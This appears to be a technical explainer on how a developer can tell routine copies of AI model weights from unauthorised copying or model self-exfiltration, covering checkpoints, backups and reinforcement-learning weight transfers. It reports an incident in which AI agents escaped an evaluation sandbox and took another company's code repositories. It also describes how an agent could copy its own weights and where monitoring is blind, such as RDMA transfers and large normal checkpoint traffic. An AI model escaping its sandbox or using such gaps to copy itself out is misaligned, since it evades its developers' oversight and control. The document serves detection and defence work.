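# Telling routine copies of AI model weights from possible self-exfiltration

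## What weight copies are and what would count as self-exfiltration

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Together with the model's code, they are enough to run it, so anyone who has the weights nearly has the model. Companies that develop large models copy weights constantly. Training jobs save them so that a crash does not wipe out weeks of work, serving systems load them onto new machines when more users arrive, and evaluation teams fetch them to test a model before release. A full copy of a large model takes up terabytes (a terabyte, or TB, is a trillion bytes), so a big developer's internal networks carry terabytes of weights on an ordinary day.

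Some researchers also worry about self-exfiltration, in which a model causes its own weights to be copied, without authorization, to a place outside its developer's control. Models have attempted something like it in staged experiments. Such a copy would probably pass through the same storage systems and cables as legitimate ones, so an investigator can learn almost nothing from the mere fact that a copy was made.

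The question became practical in July 2026, when, according to OpenAI's technical report, AI agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *But have the weights left the server*, a post on the forum LessWrong, then demanded that OpenAI show that no copy of the model was running on someone else's computer. One commenter called the request a non-sequitur because they knew of no reason to believe that any weights had leaked. A leak may well be unlikely, but a developer can only answer the demand if it can account for its copies, which is harder than it sounds.

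### How large a copy is

RAND (2024), a study by the American research organisation of how developers could protect weights, defines them as a model's learnable parameters. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, the structure that existed before training began, and the computing power to run the model. RAND adds that an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights.

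The size of a copy is the number of parameters (weights) times the bytes used to store each one. A model with one trillion parameters takes up 2 TB at a numerical precision of 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, 1 TB at 8 bits and 0.5 TB at 4 bits. Rounding the weights to fewer bits, called quantisation, reduces accuracy somewhat, but the smaller file is still a working model.

Training needs more than the weights, because the optimiser, which adjusts the weights after each batch of data, stores values of its own. Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the recent gradients (the direction and size of the change indicated by the data) and one of their squares. Developers commonly store a 32-bit version of the weights, called the master weights, alongside these averages. If the averages are also 32-bit, each parameter takes 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 bytes.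 The master weights, the averages and a few counters make up the training state, which is about 12 TB for the one-trillion-parameter model.

| What the copy holds | Bytes per parameter | 1 trillion parameters | 2.8 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at 16 bits | 2 | 2 TB | 5.6 TB |
| Weights at 8 bits | 1 | 1 TB | 2.8 TB |
| Weights at 4 bits | 0.5 | 0.5 TB | 1.4 TB |
| 32-bit master weights and two Adam averages | 12 | 12 TB | 33.6 TB |

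The last column has the dimensions of a real model, Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3. *Kimi K3*, the model card published with it in 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters and 4-bit weights in the MXFP4 format. Its predecessor had about one trillion parameters, according to *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3*, an LMSYS post about the software that runs the model.

For Kimi K3 the rule predicts 1.4 TB. *Kimi-K3 GGUF*, a page that offers a further compressed version, lists the released files at 1,453.8 GiB. A GiB is a binary gigabyte, about 7 per cent larger than a decimal one, so the files take up 1.56 TB. Roughly half of the excess comes from MXFP4, which stores a shared scale factor with every block of 32 weights, and the rest presumably comes from layers kept at higher precision. The compressed version averages 2.673 bits per weight, for which the rule predicts 0.94 TB, and it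 takes up 0.93 TB. An investigator who knows the precision and does not mix up the units can therefore recognise a full copy fairly well by its size.

RAND expects the size of frontier models to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. That seems right at the outer edge of a developer's network, where limits on outbound traffic depend on the weights being large. It is much less true inside the network, where 2 TB transfers are common.

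### Checkpoints, shards, replicas and egress

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the training state, or of the weights alone, at one moment of training. A long run produces a series of checkpoints, written at set intervals. A 12 TB checkpoint and a 2 TB checkpoint can come from the same moment of the same run. The larger one holds the training state needed to resume training, while the smaller one holds only the weights, which are enough to run the model.

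Models of this size do not fit on one chip, so engineers split them into shards, pieces that each fit in one chip's memory or in one file. LMSYS describes splitting Kimi K3's 93 layers into eight stages, with about twelve layers on each chip. Each shard is then roughly 195 GB, and the model cannot run from one shard alone. The compressed Kimi K3 is also stored as 94 files of about 9 GiB each. A log will therefore seldom contain a single entry for 1.56 TB. To find out whether a whole model moved, an investigator has to add up the pieces and check that they are all different, because eight transfers could be the same shard sent eight times.

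A replica is an additional complete copy of the weights that a developer keeps for serving, speed or recovery. Replicas account for most of the volume, since sending the one-trillion-parameter model at 16 bits to ten sites takes 20 TB of traffic. Some updates are much smaller. In the reinforcement learning set-up that LMSYS built for Kimi K3, each step sends only adapters, which are small sets of additional weights, and leaves the main weights unchanged.

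Egress is the movement of data out of a system or network, so the term is clear only when the boundary is specified. A file that moves from a test sandbox to the developer's internal network has left the sandbox but is still inside the company. For weights, the relevant boundary is the weight boundary, which encloses the systems that the developer has approved to hold them in readable form. Rented servers on another continent may be inside this boundary, while a laptop on an engineer's desk will normally be outside it.

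### Four copies that look alike

In a hypothetical log entry, a serving team's account reads 2 TB from the checkpoint store at 03:10 and writes it to a machine the security staff do not recognise.

The entry would look the same in any of four situations. The machine may be a server the team ordered last week, in which case the copy is approved and the only problem is an outdated list of machines. It may be a spare computer in the research department, where someone put the weights without asking, to save time. It may belong to a thief who has the team's password. Or an AI agent may have found the team's credentials and used them to copy its own weights to a machine the developer does not control.

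| Kind of copy | Did someone with authority approve it? | Where it ends up | What caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved copy | Yes | On a system approved to hold it | An automated job, an engineer, or an agent acting on instructions |
| Unauthorised internal copy | No | On the developer's own machines | A person, a fault or a model |
| Theft by a person | No | Outside the developer's control | An insider or an intruder |
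| Self-exfiltration | No | Outside the developer's control | The model itself |

Theft has precedents. RAND count at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cite press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. MITRE's *AI Intellectual Property Theft*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes an adversary who takes AI artefacts to steal intellectual property and cause economic harm. An investigator who finds weights outside the company should probably suspect people before the model.

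Definitions differ on whether internal copies count. PromptRiskDB's *Agency (Self-Proliferation)*, an entry in a database of AI risks, uses the wider term "self-proliferation", which includes a system copying itself within the same data centre. The wider term has some merit because the behaviour is the same wherever the copy lands. The argument for the narrower definition is that a developer can do less about a copy once it leaves the developer's servers. *Linkpost for Jan Leike on Self-Exfiltration* quotes Leike, a researcher in AI alignment, whose rule of thumb for whether a developer controls a model is "is the model running on your servers". If it is running on someone else's, the developer depends on the owner of those machines to answer and cooperate. Leike thinks exfiltration is likely impossible to reverse because copies are so easy to make and hard to track down.

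An internal copy is less serious because the developer can delete it after finding it, but it still deserves an investigation. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's brain*, a law firm's overview of weight theft, lists additional copies that lack monitoring and oversight among the ways weights become vulnerable. A forgotten copy on a research machine may be harmless now but may later be the easiest one to steal.

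### The two findings behind a verdict of self-exfiltration

If a copy turns up outside the developer's control, calling it self-exfiltration requires showing both that the copy was unauthorised and that a model caused it. Either can be true without the other. A coding agent makes an authorised copy when an engineer tells it to set up the model at a new cloud site. If an employee walks out with the weights on a disk, the copy is unauthorised but no model was involved.

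The evidence differs too. To establish whether a copy was approved, investigators check records such as deployment orders, training schedules and lists of the copies that should exist. OpenAI's clean-up shows how incomplete such a list can be. By July 23 staff had reported that all workloads of the model family were shut down and the weights locked down. On July 29 OpenAI shut down one more checkpoint of the same family, which had been running with little traffic. There is no reason to think this was sinister, since large research groups accumulate little-used checkpoints, but OpenAI took six more days to deal with it despite the emergency and outside help. OpenAI also moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began to change the encryption keys.

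Determining whether a model caused a copy requires tracing the events that led to it. The account name in a log identifies only the credential used, not who or what used it. Many automated jobs run under a service identity, an account that belongs to a task rather than a person.

A model can cause a copy indirectly, for example by writing a script on Monday that sends the weights out on Thursday, or by persuading an employee to make the copy. If a thief orders a model to fetch the weights, the copy is best understood as theft, with the model as the tool. The definition does not depend on motive, so an agent that sends its weights abroad by mistake during a routine task has still exfiltrated itself.

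Some alarming behavior falls outside the definition of self-exfiltration. The agents in the July incident exfiltrated four private code repositories from Hugging Face, but the code was somebody else's. A commenter on *But have the weights left the server* raised the possibility that the harness, the program that calls a model and carries out its actions, might leave while the weights stay where they are. This could be serious, and a search for weight copies would miss it.

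Breaking out of a sandbox also does not by itself give an agent access to the weights. Another commenter on the same post pointed out that the server that runs the model, and so holds the weights, is almost surely a different computer from the one where an agent executes its code. This is a good reason to think that most escapes do not end in self-exfiltration, but its strength depends on how well the developer has separated the two computers. On July 19, OpenAI's agents gained full control of an underlying machine and moved on through the connected environment.

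### Flow profiles and the four signs

Ordinary copies are common and varied, so no single threshold will separate them from suspicious ones. For example, a 12 TB write from a training cluster to its checkpoint store is routine, but a 0.5 TB read from that store by a sandbox where an agent runs code would be cause for alarm.

A more promising approach is to record what each kind of copy normally looks like and compare every new copy with the kind it appears to be. This record, called a flow profile, lists the normal source, destination, size, identity, trigger and timing for one kind of copy. In the profile for checkpoints of the one-trillion-parameter model, the training job's own service identity might write 12 TB, in a known number of shards, from the training cluster to one particular store. The job's step counter would trigger these writes at a regular interval. A profile for new serving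 replicas would differ in nearly every entry.

A copy can depart from its profile in four ways that an investigator can check. The first is its destination, where the simplest check is whether the receiving machine is inside the weight boundary.

The access path is the account, program and interface used to read the weights. RAND observes that most uses of weights do not require flexible read access to the full set, so a process that reads the full set through an unusual route ought to stand out. It will stand out more where few accounts have access. OpenAI has said since the incident that it is further controlling access to model weights.

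A total volume near 2 TB, 1 TB or 0.5 TB suggests a complete one-trillion-parameter model at one of the usual precisions, however the files are labeled. Timing can link a copy to an event that explains it, such as a scheduled save, a release or a machine failure. A copy made at 03:10 is unremarkable if a server failed at 03:08 and the recovery system was replacing that server.

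## Sharding, checkpoints and backups during training

A large training run moves weights constantly, almost always between machines in the same data hall. The copies that travel further are checkpoints sent to storage and the backups that other software later makes of them. Each kind of traffic is regular enough to describe in a flow profile, although failures, upgrades and carelessness disturb the pattern all the time.

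### Gathering weights inside the cluster

The 16-bit weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB. Training also needs gradients at 2 bytes per parameter and the 12-byte training state, which brings the total to 1,120 GB. The chips in the experiments described below have 40 or 80 GB of memory each. Engineers therefore give every chip an equal slice of everything and let it borrow the rest when it needs it. *Chopper* (2025), a study of inefficiency in training on GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation), describes the cycle:

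1. Before a chip computes a layer, it collects the missing shards from the other chips, an operation that engineers call an all-gather, and assembles the layer's full weights.
2. It runs the layer's forward pass, which computes the layer's output, then deletes the borrowed shards and goes on to the next layer.
3. In the backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, it gathers the same layer again, uses it and deletes it again.
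4. The chips add up their gradients, each keeps the part that belongs to its own shard, and each updates that shard locally.

*Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) gives the amount of weight data each chip receives per training step as 2 × (N − 1)/N × the model's size, where N is the number of chips sharing the weights. The 2 accounts for the forward and backward passes, and the fraction is slightly below one because each chip already holds its own shard. With 1,024 chips, each shard of the 140 GB model is about 137 MB. Each chip receives 139.9 GB in each pass, so the cluster moves about 286 TB of weights per step.

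The entire model passes through every chip twice per step, but no chip needs to hold all of it at once. In *DataStates-LLM*, a paper on a system for saving checkpoints, Maurya, Rafique and colleagues (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers. One layer of such a model is therefore about 1.75 GB, and the chip discards it after use.

None of this traffic reaches the edge of the developer's network, because training would become extremely slow if it did. Chips in one machine exchange data over dedicated links, and machines in a cluster use a fast network that reads and writes chip memory directly. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested *TierCheck*, another checkpointing system, on machines connected at 200 gigabits per second. At that speed, 140 GB takes 5.6 seconds to transfer. Over a 10-gigabit line out of the building, the same transfer would take almost two minutes, and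 a single chip would need it twice per step. If a sensor at the outer edge recorded this layer-by-layer gathering traffic, it would indicate a serious problem.

Inside the cluster, the volume of gathering traffic is a poor indicator of copying. *FCDP* (2026) describes a method that keeps the weights cached after the forward pass. This removes one of three roughly equal transfers (two of weights and one of gradients) and cuts traffic between machines by 33 per cent, so a software upgrade can abruptly change the cluster's normal traffic level. Other ways of splitting a model move hardly any weights, because each chip keeps its part and passes on intermediate results. A security team with limited monitoring capacity would do better to monitor the checkpoint store.

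### Saving a checkpoint

Recent systems save the training state in stages, and only some of the stages involve storage.

The weights and the optimiser's averages change only at the end of a step, so Maurya and colleagues copy them into the host's ordinary memory during the forward and backward passes, while training continues. If the copy has not finished when the update is due, the update waits. For one GPU's share of a 7-billion-parameter model, this snapshot took 0.6 seconds and writing it to files took 3.8 seconds. DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, took 1.9 and 16.1 seconds respectively with its default method.

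In TierCheck, each machine also sends a copy of its share of the training state to a fixed partner in the same rack, in pieces of at most 256 MiB, spaced out to avoid slowing the training traffic. This fixed pairing explains large transfers between training machines that would look odd to an analyst who expects checkpoints to go only to storage. A transfer to any machine other than the assigned partner would need another explanation.

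The write to remote storage runs in the background. Each process uploads its own shards, then a small file that marks its part as complete. A coordinator checks for all these files before it declares the checkpoint committed. A crash during the save leaves an incomplete set of shards, which the recovery software ignores. Han and colleagues' storage network ran at 400 gigabits per second, fast enough to transfer 12 TB in four minutes.

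Old checkpoints then have to be deleted. In a test with a 20-billion-parameter model, a conventional system that deleted nothing had filled 1,140 GiB by step 100. TierCheck's remote storage use returned to 228 GiB after each clean-up. It briefly peaked at 570 GiB because TierCheck deletes an old checkpoint only after the new one is committed. If a checkpoint is still there after its scheduled deletion, someone may have marked it for keeping or the clean-up may have failed, and an investigator should find out which.

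The contents of a checkpoint also affect how easily someone could misuse it. In *LLMTailor*, which presents a tool for merging checkpoints, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) note that training frameworks save the optimiser's data in shards, one for each GPU, but typically write the weights to a single consolidated file so that the model is ready to run at any time. They estimate that a complete checkpoint is at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model, because it includes the 16-bit weights as well as the training state. For a one-trillion-parameter model, that is 14 TB, compared with 12 TB for the training state alone. A job that resumes training reads all 14 TB, so a process that reads only the 2 TB weights file is doing something else. It may well be a routine evaluation, but it needs its own explanation.

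File counts are less dependable. In tests by Maurya and colleagues, DeepSpeed's default layout for a 7-billion-parameter model used 156 files, 140 of them for the weights alone. When the researchers increased the number of parallel copies of a 13-billion-parameter model from 1 to 16, the amount each GPU saved fell from 10.4 GB to 650 MB. A run that moves to a larger cluster may therefore start writing many more, much smaller pieces without any change to the model.

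### Compressed and partial saves

Some newer systems avoid writing full checkpoints whenever possible, so total size is a weaker clue than it is for finished models.

*BITSNAP* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) saves one complete base checkpoint and then records only the weights that have changed since. Between steps 500 and 501 of one small model, about 15 per cent of the 16-bit weights differed. The method stores one bit per weight to show whether it changed, plus the new values, which at 15 per cent takes up a little over a fifth of the original size. The minimum is a sixteenth, when almost nothing has changed. It also rounds the optimiser's values to 8 bits, which roughly halves the space they take up. On a single GPU, saving a 3-billion-parameter model took 4 seconds instead of 47.5.

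In *LayerCheck*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the timing of saves irregular too. Their system adds up how far each layer has drifted since its last save and writes the layer once the drift passes a threshold, or after 1,000 steps at the latest. In a deliberately harsh test for storage, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with a save allowed at every step. The default method wrote 1,692 full checkpoints averaging 106.6 GB, or 180 TB in total. LayerCheck wrote 277 partial checkpoints averaging 4.35 GB, or 1.2 TB in total.

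A detector that flags only transfers of about the size of a full save would miss all the partial saves, and one tuned to regular intervals would flag most of them. Analysts have to compare such a run with its own settings, which specify the base checkpoint the changes refer to and the layers due to be saved. However, these systems are research prototypes. Peng and colleagues used two GPU servers, LayerCheck ran on one, and TierCheck ran on 16 GPUs with models of up to 40 billion parameters. DataStates-LLM had the largest test, at 256 GPUs. The biggest developers' internal systems may differ in many details, but the basic sequence of copying to memory, writing to storage and then deleting follows from the hardware and is probably common to most of them.

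### Reading a checkpoint back

After a failure, a well-designed system restores from the nearest surviving copy. Han and colleagues simulated several kinds of failure with 20-billion-parameter models. When software crashed but the machine survived, TierCheck loaded the base checkpoint from the machine's own memory in about 5 seconds. When a machine died, its replacement fetched the state from the neighbour in just under 10 seconds. TierCheck had to read from remote storage only when a whole rack was lost, and that took 18 to 20 seconds.

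With this design, recovering from most failures requires no read from the checkpoint store. The three systems it was tested against read from shared storage after every failure. *Leto* (2026) goes further than TierCheck by using the surviving machines to handle some hardware failures without loading a checkpoint. An analyst therefore needs to know which recovery system a job uses before deciding whether a storage read is missing or extra.

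Which machines read which files during a restore is more informative than how much data they read. In TierCheck, one process on each machine works out which files its own chips need and fetches only those, so the machines together load the full training state. A single machine that reads the entire directory is doing something else, possibly merging checkpoints, as LLMTailor does when it builds a complete checkpoint from layers of several earlier ones. LayerCheck also combines layers from different saves when it restores, taking each layer from the most recent save that contains it, so even an ordinary recovery reads from many directories of different ages.

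Engineers also restore checkpoints when no hardware has failed. Maurya and colleagues mention loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's training error and are hard to prevent. Engineers usually respond by going back to an earlier checkpoint, adjusting the settings and continuing. The log then shows a read of an old checkpoint with no hardware failure around that time, and the explanation is in the experiment notes.

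### How often a run saves

Saving costs training time, but so does failing to save, because a crash wipes out everything since the last checkpoint. That loss averages half an interval per failure, as *GoCkpt* (2025) sets out. Suppose that a save costs C, failures come every M on average, and the run saves every T. The share of time lost is then roughly C/T + T/(2M). The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

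T = √(2 × C × M)

*SPARe* (2026) credits this formula to Young (1974) and Daly (2006). C is how long training stalls, which can be much shorter than the time the data takes to reach storage.

If each save delays training by 30 seconds and failures come every 3 hours (10,800 seconds), the best interval between saves is √648,000, or about 805 seconds (a little over 13 minutes). Three hours is realistic for a large run, since Han and colleagues report 419 unexpected failures in 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3, or one every 3.1 hours. The LayerCheck paper cites a report of more frequent failures, one every 45 minutes. The table applies the formula to a 12 TB training state with a 30-second delay per save and ignores downtime.

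| Average time between failures | Best interval | Saves per day | Failures per day | Written per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 27 minutes | 54 | 2 | 0.64 PB |
| 3 hours | 13 minutes | 107 | 8 | 1.3 PB |
| 45 minutes | 7 minutes | 215 | 32 | 2.6 PB |

When failures become four times as frequent, the run should save twice as often and will have to recover four times as often. A bad batch of cables could cause this, and so could a larger cluster. *SPARe* cites measurements in which the time between failures was inversely proportional to the number of GPUs, for jobs with more than 32. A team that quadruples its GPUs might double its checkpoint traffic within a day, and a detector that compares this week with last week would raise a false alarm.

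Saves that slow training less have the same effect. With DataStates-LLM, 50 training steps took 195 seconds with a save every two steps. With TorchSnapshot, an earlier system, they took 208 seconds with a save every ten. A team that switches from TorchSnapshot to DataStates-LLM can save five times as often without slowing training, and very likely will.

Real runs do not follow the formula closely. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports on a run with 504 GPUs in which a save took 18 seconds and failures came every 56.2 hours. The formula gives an interval of 45 minutes, but the team saved every 2.2 hours, and an interrupted run lost 0.98 hours of work on average. By the simple expression above, this wasted about 2.2 per cent of the time instead of 1.3. The difference is small enough that a team can choose a convenient round number. The one-trillion-parameter model in *Every Activation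 Boosted* (2025) saved every 48 minutes, after its developers had derived the same square-root rule themselves. If 48 minutes was their optimum and a save took one minute, they expected a failure about every 19 hours.

A training job can also have sound reasons to depart from the rule. *SPARe* uses a different rule when restarting the job wastes more time than redoing lost work. *Leto* counts only the failures that force it to load a checkpoint. If it can handle three quarters of failures without loading one, the relevant time between failures is four times as long and the interval doubles. To check whether a save came at the right moment, an analyst should look up the interval in the job's settings and use the formula only to judge whether a change in that interval makes sense.

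Even a leisurely schedule produces enormous volumes. A run that writes 12 TB every 30 minutes makes 48 saves and writes 576 TB a day. A stolen 2 TB copy of the weights would add about a third of one per cent, well within normal variation, so a daily total for the checkpoint store is close to useless as an alarm. (The 70-billion-parameter model described earlier, trained on 1,024 chips, gathers about as much in two steps.)

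### Backups, snapshots and retention

Checkpoints let a training run recover from a crash, while backups protect the company's data from storage failures, fires and accidental deletions. Storage administrators usually manage the backups, so the people who know the training schedule may not know what the backup software has copied.

A typical backup job starts on a schedule, reads every file that is new or changed since its last run, and writes copies to a separate storage system, preferably at another site. It runs under its own service identity, which can read nearly everything it protects. Broad access, a distant destination and activity at three in the morning are normal for this account but would look suspicious in almost any other, which is a good reason to guard it closely and restrict it to a fixed list of destinations.

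A storage snapshot preserves a file system as it stood at one moment. Taking one moves very little data, because the snapshot at first shares its stored blocks with the live files, so it may not appear in network logs at all. It still preserves every checkpoint that existed at that moment, including those that the training job prunes an hour later. If the store normally holds three 12 TB checkpoints and the administrators keep each daily snapshot for a week, the snapshots can end up preserving 252 TB of training state that the training team believes it has deleted. The data moves later, when someone restores a snapshot to another machine or the storage system sends it to a second site.

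Retention rules set how long copies are kept. A team might keep the three latest checkpoints plus one from each of the past 30 days, which takes 396 TB, whereas keeping every half-hourly save for a month would take more than 17 PB. Applying these rules also creates traffic. A job that moves older checkpoints to cheaper archive storage may copy 12 TB three weeks after the save, with no matching event in the training log.

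A broad rule can also copy weights that nobody meant to copy. Suppose a researcher puts a 2 TB set of weights in a home directory on a shared file system for an afternoon's experiment. That night, the backup job copies all home directories to a second site, where it keeps them for 90 days. The researcher deletes the original the next morning and reports in good faith that no copy remains, although the backup still exists. Replication rules, which copy every new file in a storage area to another location, can create unintended copies on a larger scale. If someone sets a training job to write to an area with such a rule, the rule sends 12 TB to the other location every half-hour.

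In each case, someone approved the rule but not these particular copies. If the copies landed on the developer's own machines, outside the systems approved for weights, they are unauthorised internal copies. If they went to an outside backup provider that can read them, the weights have crossed the weight boundary, even though nobody stole them and no model misbehaved. A provider does not hold readable weights if it has only encrypted files and the developer keeps the keys.

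A copy is unlikely to be a deliberate theft if the backup rule that made it has run every night for two years, but it calls for a closer look if somebody edited the rule an hour before the copy. Records of these rules also help with clean-up. When a developer removes old copies, as OpenAI did after the July incident, it also has to find the backups and snapshots, or the weights will remain there.

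### Flow profiles for a training run

The profiles below are for the hypothetical one-trillion-parameter model. A real developer would replace the general descriptions with named machines, accounts and intervals.

| | Gathering | Saving | Restoring | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Other chips in the same job | The job's own machines | Local memory, a neighbour or the checkpoint store | The checkpoint store or a shared file system |
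| Destination | Chips in the same cluster | A fixed neighbour, then the checkpoint store | The job's own machines | A listed backup store, often at another site |
| Size | Up to the full 2 TB per chip, twice a step | 12 to 14 TB, or much less for partial saves | Up to 14 TB, divided among many readers | Everything new since the last backup |
| Identity | The training job | The training job | The training job | The backup service |
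| Trigger | Every training step | The step counter or layer drift | A failure or a deliberate rollback | A schedule or a new file |
| Timing | Continuous | Every few minutes to every few hours | Soon after the trigger | Often at night |
| Innocent irregularities | A third less traffic after an upgrade | Incomplete sets after a crash, new file sizes after a change of cluster | Restart storms, reads from many old checkpoints | Migrations, recovery drills, weights swept up by a broad rule |

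In a restart storm, a job crashes soon after loading its checkpoint, restarts automatically and crashes again. If this happens every six minutes and each attempt reads 12 TB from storage, the job reads 120 TB in an hour. The volume is alarming, but the same account is reading the same checkpoint into the same group of machines, apart from occasional replacements, and the scheduler records every restart.

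A migration looks more suspicious because the destination is new. When a developer replaces its checkpoint store, an administrator's account copies every retained checkpoint (396 TB under the retention rule above) to machines that appear in no existing profile. The security team can check the transfer against the change order and confirm that each file moved once and that the old store was later wiped. The team should not accept a second copy of the newest checkpoint as part of the migration if it was sent to a destination not listed in the change order.

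Recovery drills are the hardest routine copies to tell from theft. To find out whether its backups work, a developer restores one onto spare machines. A full copy of the model then arrives on unfamiliar hardware, under an administrator's account, perhaps on a weekend, although nothing has failed. From the transfer log alone, investigators may not be able to distinguish this from an intruder using the administrator's password. A plan settles the question if it predates the copy, names the machines and says when the team will wipe them. Teams that run unannounced drills can still file the plan beforehand with someone in security.

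## Weight updates sent out during reinforcement learning

Most checkpoints go to storage and stay there. In reinforcement learning, the training machines also send weights to machines that run the model, often every few minutes. Some of the receiving machines may be rented, newly started or in another country. This traffic probably resembles self-exfiltration more than any other routine copying does.

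Reinforcement learning improves a model by scoring its attempts at a task. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing*, a survey of 16 open-source libraries for this kind of training, describes the process. Rollout workers, the machines that run the current model, generate several answers to each prompt, and software scores them. The trainer, which in most large runs is a separate group of machines, uses the scores to change the weights. It then sends the new weights to the rollout workers so that they generate the next answers with the new version.

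In smaller set-ups, the trainer and the rollout workers take turns on the same chips, so the weights don't have to cross the network. But *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes ByteDance's transfer system, notes that generating answers can take more than 90 per cent of the time. Developers therefore add machines just for this. Each training step then ends with a transfer of weights to those machines, typically every few minutes to tens of minutes. In the paper's largest test, 256 rollout GPUs held 16 complete copies of a one-trillion-parameter model, at about 1.06 TB each. One update delivered about 17 TB, and at one update every ten minutes the job would move 2.4 PB a day.

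GPUs often sit idle while they wait for new weights. *WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) presents a transfer library from Meta and Harvard, and reports that GPUs in one production workload spent up to 27 per cent of the run stalled on weight transfer. Developers therefore have good reason to keep replacing their transfer software, and each replacement changes what normal traffic looks like.

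### One update from start to finish

The trainer and the rollout workers divide the same model differently, so before the first update the software has to work out which weights on one side correspond to which on the other. This step is called layout discovery. Hao, Hegde and colleagues, in *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM*, give the rollout software's own loading code a dummy block of weights with the right shape but no data, and record every operation the code performs on it. Jiang and colleagues instead number all the weights and pass those numbers through the loading code, so each position ends up holding the number of the weight that belongs there. Both methods run once, at the start of the job.

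The software then draws up a transfer plan that assigns each piece of the model a sender and a receiver. In WeightBridge, the trainer sends out only one copy of the model in total, and the rollout machines pass pieces among themselves until each has what it needs. Heavy traffic between two rollout machines is therefore normal in some systems, even though neither trained anything.

Trainers commonly work with 16-bit weights while rollout workers run the model at 8 bits, so the weights must be rounded either before they are sent or after they arrive. Hao and colleagues send 16-bit weights and let the receiver round them, which takes twice as much traffic as rounding them first.

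The transfer usually runs over the cluster's fast network using remote direct memory access (RDMA), which copies data directly from one machine's memory to another's. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* explains that this bypasses the remote machine's processor and the networking part of its operating system. Monitoring software that depends on the operating system may well miss such a transfer, so an investigator would need the job's own records or counters from the network equipment.

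A rollout worker cannot run a half-updated model, so each update ends with a switch to the new weights. The LMSYS system pauses the worker, sends the weights, does any final processing such as rounding, records the new version number and resumes the worker. vLLM (2026), the project behind a widely used program for running models, offers a similar interface, with one call to initialise the connection and three to start, carry out and finish each update. Some jobs let the worker keep answering with the old weights while the new ones arrive in ordinary memory, so one machine may briefly hold two versions of the model.

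The version number is useful evidence. A legitimate transfer carries a version that some training step produced, usually a few seconds or minutes earlier.

### Broadcast, direct transfer and pulling

In a broadcast, the trainer assembles each block of weights and sends the whole block to every rollout chip, which keeps its own part and discards the rest. If a model is split eight ways, each chip discards seven eighths of what it receives. All the machines have to take part at the same time, and the software fixes in advance which machines are in the group. One crashed machine can make the whole transfer fail, and a new machine cannot join until the software rebuilds the group. Because the group is fixed, security staff would find it easy to notice an extra recipient.

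Direct peer-to-peer transfer sends each shard straight from a trainer to the rollout chips that need it. LMSYS keeps a 32 GB copy of a rollout-side shard in ordinary memory for each training process and writes it from there to the rollout chips. This avoids most of the waste, although broadcast was faster for some smaller models. Direct transfer can also create a queue when many replicas draw on the same sender. With 16 replicas, Jiang and colleagues found that the LMSYS method took 34 times as long as their own.

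With pull-based transfer, each rollout worker requests the weights when it is ready. ByteDance's TensorHub has a central server that keeps a list of which machines hold which version but stores no weights itself. The server directs each request to the least busy machine with the requested version, preferably in the same data centre. That machine may be another rollout worker. Machines can join or restart at any time. Because transfers have no fixed source or schedule, a log of network connections will look disorderly, but the server's list shows which machines were supposed to have which version.

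Published weight-update times for models of about one trillion parameters vary widely. *checkpoint-engine 0.4.0* (2026), the page for a tool that updates Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, lists an update time of about 20 seconds across thousands of GPUs. Perplexity, an AI search company, reached about 1.3 seconds, according to hapticpaper's *Weight Transfer for RL Post-Training in under 2 seconds* (2026), a summary of the company's work.

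| Source | Method | Time | Hardware | Broadcast in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *checkpoint-engine 0.4.0* | Broadcast | About 20 s | Thousands of GPUs | Same method |
| LMSYS | Direct | 7.2 s | 64 machines with eight H100 GPUs each | 53 s |
| Hao and colleagues | Pull | 7.5 s | 48 machines with eight H100 GPUs each | Not given |
| Ye and colleagues | Pull | 3.1 s | 1,024 GPUs of the H100's generation | 5.3 s |
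| hapticpaper, on Perplexity | Direct | About 1.3 s | 256 training and 128 rollout GPUs | Not given |

These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because the tests moved different amounts of data over different networks. LMSYS sent an 8-bit model of about 1 TB. Hao and colleagues sent 16-bit weights to four replicas, 7.9 TB in all. Ye and colleagues had no real model of this size, so they made one by repeating the layers of a 260-billion-parameter model four times. The broadcast baselines differ by a factor of ten, so "seven times faster than broadcast" means little unless the test set-up is also given.

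Inside a cluster, a legitimate copy of the entire model can finish before a person could read the alert about it. The same 7.9 TB would take about an hour and three quarters over a 10-gigabit line, so full updates of this kind would exceed almost any cap on outbound bandwidth.

### Why about 99 per cent of the weights stay the same

Sending every weight at each step is wasteful, because most of the weights that the rollout workers use are identical from one step to the next. The trainer's 32-bit master weights change only slightly at each step, and most of these changes disappear when the weights are rounded to BF16, the usual 16-bit format. Near 0.02, for example, the values that BF16 can represent are about 0.00012 apart. According to notes on a 2026 talk from AI Engineer, a conference series, the Adam optimizer scales its updates so that their size depends mainly on the learning rate (the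 setting for how far each step may go), even when the raw gradients vary widely.

Suppose a training step moves a weight near 0.02 by 0.000001. The weight would need about 120 such steps in one direction to get from one BF16 value to the next, so each step has around a 0.8 per cent chance of changing its rounded value. The master weights keep the small changes, which add up until the rounded value changes.

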